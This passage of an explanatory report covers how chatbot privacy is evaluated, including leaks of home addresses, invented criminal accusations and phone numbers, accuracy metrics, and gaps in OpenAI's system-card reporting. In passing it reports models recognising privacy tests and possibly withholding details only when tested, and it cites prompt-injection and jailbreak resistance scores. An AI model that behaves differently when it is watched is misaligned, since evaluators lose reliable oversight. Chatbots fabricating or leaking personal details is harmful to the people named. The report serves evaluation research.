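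Sherman replies that "public" covers very different degrees of access. To consult a paper record, a person would need to know roughly where someone lives, visit a government office and perhaps wait. Anyone in the country can get a data broker's listing with little more than a name and a small payment. Abusers have used such listings to find and attack people, so he thinks easier access increases the risk. Harrison Dupré adds that broker sites are crowded and hard to interpret, and that Grok was remarkably good at sorting through them and matching the results with other sources.

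In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) report that their agent identified people from pseudonymous online profiles and conversations with high precision, doing work that would take a human investigator hours. They conclude that "practical obscurity", the protection people get from being difficult to find, no longer holds for pseudonymous users. Their test covered identities rather than addresses, but the same reasoning applies to any detail that was safe mainly because finding it took time.

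Official and company rules lean towards treating these disclosures as harmful. *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025), an entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, classes Grok's answers as a harm that has already happened rather than a potential risk. The entry relies on news reports, so it doesn't independently confirm the disclosures. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should withhold private information even if it is available online. xAI's position is less clear. Its terms of service forbid users to violate anyone's privacy, but according to Harrison Dupré, Grok's model card doesn't list requests for personal information among the harmful requests that its filters should reject.

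Chen and colleagues asked 60 people, recruited mainly through academic networks, whether it is an invasion of privacy for a stranger to profile someone from public data. Their answers ranged from "not an invasion" to "very severe invasion". But the same people rated the exposure of someone's location, including their home address, at 6.9 out of 7 for severity, and they considered information that a model had pieced together from several sources more invasive than details it had simply found. Many seem to object more to the result than to the reading of public pages.

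The view that public records are free to use is harder to defend when the information has been deleted. Chen and colleagues describe a dispute in China over a chatbot that allegedly gave out someone's social media ID after the original post had been deleted. People in the industry called this a by-product of gathering information the way a search engine does, and asked for tolerance while the technology matures. Several legal experts replied that publishing something once doesn't make it public forever, and that keeping contact details after deletion may be unlawful.

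Much of the disagreement is about how much easier an assistant makes it to find someone. Evaluators could measure this by giving testers the names of consenting volunteers and having some use an ordinary search engine and others use the assistant. If both groups find the same addresses in about the same time, the assistant adds little to the existing risk. The argument that it merely repeats public records is much weaker if it finds in ten seconds what would otherwise take an hour. Chen and colleagues' comparison with doctoral students comes closest to this test, but it covers facts of every kind, most of them less sensitive than an address.

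Until such results exist, an evaluator can label each correct detail by its source: published by the person for that purpose, found in a public record or broker listing, or not found anywhere public. The measured leak rate can depend entirely on which of these sources count as leaks. If all ten of the current home addresses in Futurism's test came from data brokers, Grok's leak rate would be 30% if broker listings count and zero if they don't.

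## Measuring invented personal details

In August 2024, the German journalist Martin Bernklau typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to see how it would pick up his articles. According to Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), Copilot called him an escapee from a psychiatric institution, a convicted child abuser and a conman who preyed on widowers. Bernklau had covered trials in Tübingen for decades, and Heise's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* explains that the crimes were those of defendants he had written about. It warns that the same could happen to lawyers and judges.

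Magnussen and Böhme (2026), in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, report that Copilot's text also contained Bernklau's phone number and home address. Copilot therefore leaked real details about Bernklau and invented false accusations against him. A test that looked only for leaks or only for false statements would have missed one of the two.

The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* reports that Microsoft could delete the false entries only temporarily and that prosecutors declined to press charges. Microsoft also added a filter that stopped Copilot from using Bernklau's name at all. An evaluator who repeated the question after that would have recorded no false statements. Magnussen and Böhme object that such a filter corrects nothing and can keep readers and employers from finding a journalist's work.

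### The noyb complaints

The Austrian privacy group noyb has taken similar cases to regulators. In 2024, it complained that OpenAI would not correct a person's date of birth. According to Heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI replied that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts.

The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT who he was. Euronews (2025) reports that ChatGPT described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year sentence. The story was false, but it correctly gave his hometown and the number and gender of his children, which made it easier to believe that the story was about him.

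noyb's *Complaint* (2025), which the group sent to the Norwegian data protection authority on 20 March 2025, relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law. This article requires personal data to be accurate. The group wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust its model. The Irish Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority by June 2025, and noyb still listed the case as pending in late November 2026.

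ChatGPT no longer tells the story about Holmen. Heise reports that noyb attributes the change to ChatGPT's access to web search. If so, the model's weights may still link Holmen with murder, and only a test with search turned off could show it.

### Private numbers given out as business numbers

Daniel Abraham was the software developer in Eileen Guo's MIT Technology Review article of May 2026. Gemini gave out his private number as customer service for the payment app PayBox, which doesn't offer customer service on WhatsApp. apd.cat's *Requests to delete AI data grow 400%* (2026) reports that people kept writing to him daily after he asked for the number to be removed. The 400% is the growth in deletion requests over seven months, according to DeleteMe, a company that sells data removal. Without the starting number, readers can learn little from it about how common such errors are.

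*El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a more puzzling case, which came to light in November 2026. Chatbots gave out the phone number of Fernando, a Spanish engineer, as that of pharmacies and shops. Between August and October, he received at least eight calls or messages. One woman wanted a refund from an online pharmacy, another asked about a gynaecological laser treatment, and other people wanted a used mountain bike, a delivery of mangoes or a car wash. Where Fernando could trace the source, it was mostly Gemini Flash, but ChatGPT had given his number to a Russian cook trying to reach a restaurant.

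The phone number is real, but it does not belong to a pharmacy. It would pass a format check and a check that the line is in use, and it might pass a search for matching numbers in training data. An evaluator would catch the error only by checking whether the number belongs to the business in the question. The error also exposed the people who relied on it, since the woman who asked about the laser treatment sent a stranger her name, her photo and details of her health.

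*ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* (Elia, 2026) gives two possible explanations for why the assistants gave out Fernando's mobile number. Fernando has had the number since 2021 and suspects that it once belonged to a company. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, finds it plausible that the assistants are retrieving numbers that web pages associate with businesses. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggests that the models may have generated the number without any such record. Models don't choose digits with equal probability, so some numbers can come up repeatedly.

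Google also told the Spanish newspaper El País that the cause might be a hallucination, meaning false or invented output, according to Radar Digital. A Google search for the number found nothing, which is some evidence against a current listing, though the training data could have included an old page that has since disappeared. The variety of businesses also fits an invented number better than one old listing. But two companies' models produced the same number, which would be a remarkable coincidence unless it was in both models' training data or its digits form an especially likely pattern.

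An evaluator could test these explanations by asking both models, with search off, for the numbers of hundreds of real and non-existent businesses. If Fernando's number came up for businesses that don't exist, it would probably be a default answer. If it came up only with search on, it might come from the fetched pages. A test that starts with Fernando's name would probably miss the problem, because none of the people who reached him had asked about him.

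### Eight kinds of inaccuracy

Magnussen and Böhme call any output that contains inaccurate personal data a *personal data accuracy failure*. The term covers inventions, but also old information, mistaken identity and errors that the model copied from a source. They distinguish eight dimensions:

| Dimension | What goes wrong | False statement | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | The model invents something about the person | The law professor Jonathan Turley faced a harassment accusation, reported in a newspaper article | Neither the accusation nor the article existed |
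| Role | The event is real, but the person's part in it is wrong | Brian Hood was guilty in an Australian bribery scandal | He was the whistleblower |
| Relation | A real connection becomes a different one | Mark Walters was treasurer of a foundation | The foundation gave him an award |
| Identity | The model confuses or merges people with similar names | One Senator Grundy served in both the 1830s and 1929–30 | These were two men |
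| Time | The information is outdated or has the wrong date | Nicola Sturgeon was Scotland's first minister in December 2024 | She resigned in 2023 |
| Location | The place is wrong | Barack Obama was born in Kenya | He was born in Hawaii |
| Context | The information comes from a different setting | Bob Marley said in an interview that he shot a sheriff | It is a line from his song |
| Inference | The model draws an unsupported conclusion | Alice is a mother, because she is a woman | Alice has no children |

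One answer can be wrong in several ways. For example, a chatbot said that Clyde Vanel, a New York politician, had been accused of harassment and had lost his committee posts. He had actually called for another politician to resign over harassment, so the chatbot got his role wrong, and it invented the loss of his posts.

The dimensions are useful for choosing test questions, because a test of only simple facts would miss errors like those about Bernklau and Hood. They are harder to use for scoring, because the right label can depend on a cause that nobody knows. For example, the error about Fernando's number is one of time if the number once belonged to a pharmacy, but one of fact if the model made up the connection. Magnussen and Böhme started with five dimensions, reached eight after discussions with experts, and expect to revise the list. They do not report whether different people would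 label the same errors the same way.

They also argue that a benchmark should count only the inaccuracies that the model introduces. This would exclude errors that the model faithfully repeats from a web page, although the person affected gets just as many calls. Evaluators need the narrower count to improve the model, but they need to count both kinds of error to learn how a product affects people. Logging the fetched pages lets them report the two kinds separately.

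#### Whether privacy research neglects the problem

Magnussen and Böhme say that research on language models and privacy concentrates on leaks and overlooks accuracy. They reviewed several widely cited surveys and found that none mentioned the accuracy of personal data. One discussed how the GDPR's right to erasure applies to language models, but not the law's accuracy principle. Mireshghallah and Li's list of privacy incidents fits this pattern, since it has no entry for invented details.

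One of those surveys did name hallucination as a privacy and security risk, and the evidence for neglect is weaker outside them. Legal scholars have written about inaccurate output and the GDPR, and incident databases record such cases under false information rather than privacy. *The Personalization Mirage* measured how often models invent details about their users. Hallucination researchers have also studied invented details about people without calling it privacy research. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier dataset, HalluEntity, in which annotators marked the invented parts of 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5.

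The claim of neglect is therefore right about the surveys but too broad for research as a whole. The larger gap concerns private people, because biographies usually cover people with a public record that evaluators can check. Magnussen and Böhme found few documented failures of any kind, and many had already led to a complaint to a regulator or provider. Such cases can show what goes wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

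### Questions that provoke invention

The simplest test uses questions with known answers. The evaluator compiles facts about people, asks the chatbot for each one and marks the answer as correct, wrong or an abstention. An abstention means that the chatbot says it doesn't know or declines to answer. Each fact needs a date, since an answer that was right last year may now be wrong.

Testers don't need records to check a chatbot's answers about non-existent people, because any personal detail it gives is wrong. Staufer and Morehouse used such questions to reveal confident default answers.

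These tests may underestimate fabrication about real people. Obeso and colleagues cite research that found internal signals in language models that track whether a name is familiar and affect whether the model answers or abstains. A completely unfamiliar name may therefore be an easy case. The names of Bernklau and Holmen may have been harder because the training data contained enough about them to make the names familiar but not enough for the model to answer correctly. An evaluator could check this by comparing results for non-existent people with results for volunteers who have a small online presence.

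A false-premise question assumes something untrue, such as asking why Ingrid Vasko left a clinic where she never worked. A good answer corrects the premise or says that the chatbot has no information about it. If the chatbot gives a reason, it has accepted the premise and invented another detail. The score is the share of false premises that the chatbot accepts, but a matched set of true premises is needed to interpret it. A chatbot that accepts 5% of the false premises but also rejects 60% of the true ones is disputing most premises, true or false, rather than recognising errors.

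A pressure test continues after the chatbot says "I don't know". The evaluator asks again, insists that the information exists or says that a rough answer will do, and records the turn in which the chatbot first invents a detail. Suppose that in each turn, the chatbot invents a detail in 10% of the conversations where it has not yet done so. After five turns, 41% of the conversations (1 − 0.9⁵) contain an invented detail, while a test that stopped after the first answer would have reported 10%.

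Some of that increase could come from asking five times rather than from the pressure. To separate the two, the evaluator can ask the original question five times, each in a new conversation. Non-existent people make the clearest targets because the chatbot has no real details about them to leak. With a real person, a detail that appears under pressure could be a leak or an invention, and the evaluator has to check which.

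Even without adversarial pressure, a follow-up question can expose someone else's details. When Gizmodo's reporter asked ChatGPT for his own phone number, it first gave one that was out of date. When he asked for another, it gave the number of a different person with the same name.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Long answers mix true and false statements, so a single score for the whole answer doesn't show which statements are false. Methods such as FActScore and SAFE split the answer into small claims, search for evidence on each and report how many are supported. According to Obeso and colleagues, a single sentence can yield tens of claims, each needing several searches.

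Counting all claims equally can also be misleading. ChatGPT's answer about Holmen contained at least three correct details (his hometown and the number and gender of his children) and three false ones (the murders, the attempted murder and the sentence). Those six details give a score of 50%, and the score would be the same if the false ones had been about his hobbies. Evaluators should therefore also report the share of answers that contain at least one seriously harmful falsehood.

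Obeso and colleagues checked entities (names, dates, places, organisations and citations) instead of claims. They had Claude 4 Sonnet find the entities in each answer, search the web and label each one as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels (95% interval about 71% to 92%). The researchers also inserted errors into Wikipedia passages. The system found 729 of the 904 errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

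As with judge models, false alarms like these inflate the count when the problem is rare. If 10% of the entities in a set of answers were invented, the system would flag about 22%. An evaluator can estimate the true share with this formula:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Here the correction gives (22.3 − 15.8) / (80.6 − 15.8), or 10%. It works only if the error rates are the same for the answers under test as for the Wikipedia passages. This is doubtful for private people, because the web contains much less evidence about them.

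Obeso and colleagues count an entity as hallucinated if the search finds insufficient information, so they would count a real but unpublished phone number as a fabrication. The web searches that researchers used to check ChatGPT's output in 2023 have the same flaw for private details.

Entity checks can also miss false claims about roles and relations. Bernklau, Tübingen and the trials were all real, but his supposed connection to the crimes was false. Although Obeso and colleagues found that their labels sometimes covered whole false claims as well, a test for such errors should be designed to check claims.

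Their main aim was to detect inventions while the model is still writing. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the model's internal state and flag doubtful entities. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the best probe reached an AUC of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. A method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ reached 0.71. Probes need access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use them on a commercial chatbot, but they can sample its answers. Fernando's case illustrates the limits of sampling, since a model can repeat the same wrong number.

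### Accuracy, abstention and guessing

When every question has a known answer, three measures summarise the results:

- accuracy = correct answers / all questions
- abstention rate = abstentions / all questions
- guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions)

The guessing rate covers only the questions that the chatbot failed to answer correctly. It is the share of them on which the chatbot gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. In this invented example, three chatbots each answer 100 questions about people's published work details:

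| Chatbot | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50% | 60% |
| B | 20 | 32 | 48 | 20% | 40% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Chatbot C refuses everything, so it never invents anything and gets a perfect guessing rate, but it is useless. Chatbot B has a better guessing rate than A but gives more wrong answers, because it knows less and so has more opportunities to guess. None of these measures is enough on its own to compare chatbots, so evaluators should publish all three counts.

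#### PersonQA

For a time, OpenAI measured fabrication about people with PersonQA, an in-house set of questions about publicly available facts. The company's *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reported accuracy and a "hallucination rate" for three models. Both figures seem to be shares of all questions, in which case they also imply a guessing rate:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Implied guessing rate |
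|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 75% |

The newer o3 answered more questions correctly than o1 but also gave about twice as many wrong answers, because it rarely abstained. Accuracy alone would have made this look like a plain improvement.

These scores are now out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) instead used claim-by-claim checks of long answers, including answers to FActScore's requests for biographies. Such checks can catch invented details that nobody asked about, which short questions can't. But the biographies are of people with Wikipedia pages, so neither test measures how often a chatbot invents details about someone like Ingrid.

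#### Guessing rates in autumn 2026

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes guessing rates for current models, which it calls hallucination rates. Its AA-Omniscience test asks about general facts, not private people. In October and November 2026, the firm reported these results:

| Model | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
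| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The settings differed somewhat; for example, Astra and Opus ran at maximum effort and Carbon at high effort. Even so, leading models clearly differ in how readily they guess when they lack a fact.

The table is not a ranking of privacy risks, because only a test on private people could establish whether its guessing rates carry over to them. A model trained to decline questions about private people could guess often about history and hardly ever about phone numbers. On the other hand, a model knows few facts about most private people, so it could guess on nearly every question about them. If a model didn't know 95 out of 100 such facts, a guessing rate of 59% would produce about 56 invented answers, and a rate of 11% would produce about ten.

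### Measuring leaks and fabrication together

No established benchmark appears to score current chatbots for both leaks and fabrications on the same prompts. Some studies have recorded both. Futurism's test of Grok counted correct and wrong addresses but covered only 33 people. Makhlouf and colleagues separated GPT-Neo's real contact details from its false ones, but GPT-Neo is an old base model. Staufer and Morehouse counted right and wrong answers about volunteers, but their tool asks a model to complete words rather than answer questions.

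Separate tests are a problem because a change that improves one score can worsen the other. Magnussen and Böhme cite a study of models that remove private information from users' text. The models sometimes replaced it with plausible inventions, which would look like a success in a test for leaks. Web search can have the opposite effect, as in this invented example, where an evaluator asks for the private mobile numbers of 100 volunteers and the public numbers of their workplaces:

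| Setting | Private number: correct | Private number: wrong | Private number: withheld | Public number: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search off | 2 | 58 | 40 | 30 |
| Search on | 30 | 10 | 60 | 90 |
| Search on, with a privacy rule | 1 | 2 | 97 | 88 |

Turning search on reduces wrong private numbers from 58 to 10 but raises correct ones from 2 to 30, so it would look better on a fabrication test and worse on a leak test. An evaluator with both sets of results can see that the privacy rule solves most of both problems and hardly affects the public numbers. The last column would show whether the chatbot was refusing everything.

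In a test that asks for both workplace and private numbers, a correct workplace number is a success, but a correct private number is a leak. The chatbot should abstain when asked for a private number, whether or not it could give the correct one. Applying the usual accuracy score to both kinds of number would therefore reward leaks.

The evaluator could also use the same prompts to ask about non-existent people and businesses, which would show how many wrong numbers are defaults, and then look for numbers that recur across unrelated questions. If a chatbot gives the same number for a pharmacy, a restaurant and a bicycle shop, that number deserves attention even if each answer is scored as an ordinary error, because one person may be getting all the calls.

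## Published results and reporting standards

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, describing the model and its safety tests. OpenAI's cards for two releases in 2025 gave separate scores for personal data. Readers can easily mistake these scores for leak rates.

### OpenAI's scores for personal data

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers an assistant that can browse websites and use a user's connected accounts. OpenAI trained it not to search for or infer details that people expect to stay private, and tested it in several ways. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, has one row for personal data.

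Several of the scores use a measure called "not_unsafe", the share of answers that don't break OpenAI's policies. For ChatGPT agent, language models judged the answers. A refusal passes, and so does any other answer the judge finds acceptable.

| Model | Test | What OpenAI counted | Result | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Standard set, "semi-restrictive" personal data | Answers within policy | 99.6% | None |
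| ChatGPT agent | Standard set, "restricted" personal data | Answers within policy | 98.8% | None |
| ChatGPT agent | Harder set, all privacy categories | Answers within policy | 93.2% | o3: 92.5% |
| ChatGPT agent | Privacy-invasive tasks | Correct refusals | 98.5% | None |
| ChatGPT agent | Tasks with a high risk of oversharing | Tasks with no accidental sharing | 8 of 8 | None |
| ChatGPT agent | Attacks seeking data already in the conversation | Attacks resisted | 78% | Operator o3: 80% |
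| ChatGPT agent | Attacks seeking data the agent would have to fetch | Attacks resisted | 67% | Operator o3: 75% |
| ChatGPT agent | PersonQA, with web access | Wrong answers | 4.3% | o3: 2.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Harder set, personal data | Answers within policy | 96.6% | GPT-5.1 Thinking: 93.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | Harder set, personal data | Answers within policy | 100% | GPT-5.1 Instant: 100% |

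Each row gives two models' scores on the same test, so those scores are comparable, but scores in different rows usually aren't. For example, ChatGPT agent's 99.6% measures how it answers its user, while its 67% measures how well it resists malicious instructions hidden in a web page. OpenAI measured that resistance without the filters and monitors used in the finished product.

The system cards for ChatGPT agent (July 2025) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) both report results on a harder test set called "Production Benchmarks", which draws on examples that represent real use. ChatGPT agent scored 93.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 96.6%, but OpenAI may have changed the conversations, policies or judge between the two tests, so the scores aren't enough to show an improvement.

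Small differences within a row may also be due to chance. If ChatGPT agent and o3 had answered separate random samples, OpenAI would have needed about 10,000 conversations per model to distinguish 93.2% from 92.5% with 95% confidence. Giving both models the same conversations could reduce that number, but the card doesn't state how many there were. The sample size is clear for the oversharing tasks, but eight successes out of eight are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 31%.

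PersonQA measures how often a model invents details about people, not how often it leaks them. Web access reduced o3's wrong answers from 33% to 2.4%. But when o3 didn't answer correctly, it still gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining about 71% of the time, compared with 80% without web access. Its errors fell mainly because it found more correct answers, not because it was much more likely to abstain when it didn't find one.

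#### A category that disappeared

By July 2026, this benchmark no longer had a published score for personal data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists eight categories, including extremism, self-harm and gore. In a note, OpenAI says it merged two older categories and renamed another, but doesn't mention personal data. The August update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), lists the same eight.

OpenAI may still run the test without publishing the result, so the missing row isn't evidence that newer models do worse. But readers can no longer follow the score from one release to the next. Scores from older cards aren't a reliable substitute, because OpenAI warns that its policies, judges and data sets change and that readers should generally not compare scores across cards.

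#### Attacks and everyday use

The personal-data scores also don't measure how well the models resist jailbreaks. ChatGPT agent's separate jailbreak results cover illicit activity, violence, sexual content, and a combined category of abuse, disinformation and hate. GPT-5.2's results combine all the tested categories into one figure.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test design that would suit personal data better. An automated attacker adapts its approach over several turns, and the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in *n* attempts. OpenAI reports how the success rate changes with *n*. A separate test uses fixed prompts, half of them from an attacker that OpenAI didn't use to generate training data, and reports results with 95% confidence intervals. If OpenAI ran the multi-turn test on requests for consenting volunteers' private details, it could report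 the share of volunteers whose details a persistent attacker obtains.

These difficult tests don't measure how often failures happen in ordinary use. To estimate that rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model write its own final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. OpenAI predicted that about 8.6 in 100,000 replies would break the harassment policy.

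The same method could estimate how often a chatbot gives out private contact details without an attack. If these leaks were equally rare, at 8.6 per 100,000 replies, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 1,000 would raise about 12 false alarms for every real leak. OpenAI would therefore need to verify the flagged details.

#### Which settings the developer reports

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra includes a disclaimer that the evaluation scores are "the maximum at any effort", where effort is the setting for how much the model reasons. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that the system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its tests.

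Reporting only the best setting would be especially misleading for privacy, because an attacker would look for the worst one. It also makes a perfect score by chance more likely. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 97% at each of five effort settings, and the developer runs 100 independent prompts at each. A single setting has about a 5% chance of a perfect score, but the chance that at least one of the five is perfect is about 22%.

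For the safety tests in its August update, OpenAI used the lowest reasoning settings because they represent the vast majority of use. This is sensible for estimating typical behaviour, but it could miss leaks that appear when a model reasons at length. Ahrend and colleagues found many more planted details in models' output when they requested step-by-step reasoning.

Results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, then published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarises OpenAI's findings that the GPT-6.2 models initially resisted jailbreaks less well, and that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. A model that recognises a privacy test might withhold a number it would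 give to an ordinary user.

### AILuminate's privacy grade

AILuminate is a public benchmark for AI safety from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers. Version 1.0, from December 2024, has 12 hazard categories, one of which is privacy. MLCommons publishes a grade for each category as well as an overall grade.

The grades compare a chatbot with a reference system built from smaller open models. "Good" means that the chatbot breaks the rules between 0.5 and 1.5 times as often as the reference. Two chatbots graded "Good" could therefore differ threefold in how often they break the rules. The grades also can't be converted into OpenAI's percentages, because the prompts, rules and judges differ.

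AILuminate uses language models to assess a chatbot's answers against written rules. These models don't check with the person concerned whether a phone number is real, so the grade measures how the chatbot responds to risky requests rather than its verified leak rate. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret to prevent developers from training their models on them.

### Law and official advice

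European law requires developers to protect personal data but doesn't prescribe a test for leaks. Official guidance is more specific about which attacks to consider.

| Source | Status | What it means for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Binding law | Organisations must be able to demonstrate that they comply, including with the accuracy principle |
| EU AI Act | Binding law | Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content; those with the riskiest models must also do adversarial testing |
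| European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024 | Official interpretation of the GDPR | Sets out when a model counts as anonymous and which attacks matter |
| Recommendations from the CNIL, France's data protection authority (2025) | Advice | Developers should analyse and document whether someone could extract personal data from a model |
| NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024) | Voluntary US guidance | Suggests red teaming for training-data leaks and disclosure of personal information |

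The European Data Protection Board brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. It wrote Opinion 28/2024 at the request of the Irish authority. According to the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if both of these are very unlikely:

- someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model
- someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether or not they intend to.

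An assessment of whether a model is anonymous has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain personal data from it. The European Data Protection Board's list of attacks includes membership inference, attribute inference (working out a person's characteristics), regurgitation of training data, and attempts to reconstruct that data from the model. If a model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model itself, but it still applies to any personal data that a chatbot handles in use.

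The board describes the acceptable likelihood as "insignificant" but gives no number, so an evaluator can't turn the opinion into a simple pass mark. A low leak rate per attempt may not be enough, since an attacker can try thousands of times. A high refusal rate isn't enough either, because the 2023 attack on ChatGPT extracted personal data without asking for it.

If a chatbot makes up a phone number for Ingrid Vasko, the number isn't evidence that her data is in the model, but it could still breach the GDPR's accuracy principle, which is the basis of noyb's complaint about Arve Hjalmar Holmen. A test that covers only anonymity would therefore leave out part of what the GDPR protects.

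Data protection authorities have disagreed about whether large language models themselves store personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's authority argued in a discussion paper that they don't, although a chatbot's inputs and outputs can contain such data. The European Data Protection Board's opinion a few months later requires a case-by-case assessment of each model. The opinion doesn't bind developers directly, but the board can issue a binding decision if a national authority departs from it.

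The AI Act's disclosure rule gives evaluators some background but no test results. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the model is not a modified version of an earlier one. Evaluators can't infer from this whether GPT-6 Astra memorised the same phone numbers as GPT-5.2.

### An audit specification

Staufer and colleagues' audits of what models associate with people's names led to several misunderstandings. Some readers confused these associations with a chat product's saved memories. Others thought that a probable guess about a named person had nothing to do with privacy, or that a correct answer proved memorisation. Some mistook the two-letter cues for a privacy safeguard, when they were only a way to test closed models.

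Staufer and colleagues therefore propose that every audit should specify four things:

1. **What counts as an association.** It could be a factual claim, an inferred trait, a claim about a relationship or an evaluation. Ingrid can check a phone number against her own records, but there is no such record for "Ingrid is a careless nurse". Some claims combine several types. In the researchers' example, "Anna's father was a good cook" contains both a family relationship and an opinion.

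2. **What the outputs can certify.** An output shows that the model made a claim under particular conditions. It doesn't show whether the model memorised a record, inferred the claim from context, combined indirect clues or relied on what is common in the population. Deciding between these takes other evidence, such as a search of the training data.

3. **What evidence is sufficient.** The researchers suggest checking whether an answer is stable across prompts and random seeds, which are starting values for the model's random choices. They also list baselines, timestamps and model versions. They name these kinds of evidence without setting a minimum number of repetitions.

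4. **Whom the evidence is for.** It might help a person to understand a model, a developer to fix a fault or a complainant to bring a legal case. The researchers warn that an audit with no link to a remedy can identify problems without helping anyone to solve them.

How the results will be used affects how much detail the evaluator needs to keep. A few repeated answers may be enough for someone who is only curious. A developer needs the exact prompt and settings to reproduce a fault, and a regulator needs a record that someone else can check. In Staufer and Morehouse's study, a lawyer advises keeping timestamps, model versions, the number of calls and the exact prompts.

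The number of calls matters because a rare answer can look typical when shown alone. A screenshot of a false accusation shows that the chatbot made it, but not whether it did so in one call out of one or one out of 500. A single case may still justify a complaint, but a claim that the chatbot "usually" accuses someone requires the total number of calls.

An audit should also state which language it used and allow for several true answers. The LMP2 tool works only in English and with the Latin alphabet. If a person has two jobs, an answer that names one of them is correct but incomplete, and an answer that names a previous employer is outdated rather than invented.

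The specification was designed for people who examine their own names, so it omits details that an adversarial test needs, namely the attacker's knowledge, pretexts and budget. It also doesn't cover pages fetched by a search tool.

### A checklist applied to GPT-5.2

Adding those missing items gives a checklist for privacy reports. The table applies it to GPT-5.2 Thinking's 96.6% for personal data.

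| What a report should give | What OpenAI's card gives |
|---|---|
| The details and people tested | The category "personal data" |
| A definition of failure | An answer that OpenAI's policy disallows |
| Separate counts of leaks, inventions and refusals | One combined score |
| The attacker's knowledge and methods | Difficult conversations representative of real use |
| The number of people, prompts and attempts | No numbers for this test |
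| The model version and date | Model name and publication date, but no test date |
| Search, memory, reasoning and filter settings | The "Thinking" label, without the other settings |
| The method of checking whether details are real | A policy check, with no comparison against records |
| The judge's error rates | No rates, though OpenAI found judge errors in other tests |
| Controls and harmless requests | Scores for earlier models, but no matching harmless requests |
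| A margin of error | None for this score |
| Limits on what the result means | A warning that the error rate doesn't represent average use |

OpenAI may have recorded the information even where the checklist is blank. The card covers dozens of tests, and a full account of each would make it much longer. A technical appendix could hold the details without making the main results harder to read.

The missing sample size may be 29 conversations. If each conversation either passes or fails, 29 is the smallest number that can produce the score of 96.6%, with 28 passes. GPT-5.1 Thinking's score of 93.1% matches 27 passes out of 29. Larger samples, such as 290, could also produce both scores.

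If there were 29 conversations, GPT-5.2 Thinking's apparent improvement came from a single answer, and the 95% interval for its score would run from about 83% to 99%. With 290 conversations, the interval would be about 94% to 98%. GPT-5.2 Instant's perfect score, if based on only 29 conversations, would be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

The score supports only the claim that GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers complied with OpenAI's policy in most of the difficult conversations that OpenAI selected. Even with a large sample, it wouldn't show that the model leaked real details in 3.4% of conversations, because some failures could have been invented details that the judge marked unsafe, and some passes could have been cases where the model had nothing to leak.

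The most useful addition would be a table of outcomes. For example, OpenAI could report how many answers contained a verified private detail, a wrong detail, a refusal or an honest "I don't know". If it also reported the number of conversations, readers could calculate leak and fabrication rates.

A report should also record corrections. The GPT-6 Astra card has a dated change log, where OpenAI says it corrected some health scores after finding an error in the test's configuration. A similar log for privacy tests would let readers tell whether a new score reflects a different model or a corrected measurement.

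### Repeating a test without exposing people

Publishing the exact prompts makes a test easier to repeat, but in a privacy test they may contain people's names, workplaces and old addresses. Publishing the answers too would expose every leaked detail again. Even without the answers, the prompts would give readers a list of targets and a set of attacks to try.

Publishing the names used in a test can make it less useful, because a developer could block those names without protecting anyone else, as Microsoft did with Martin Bernklau's name.

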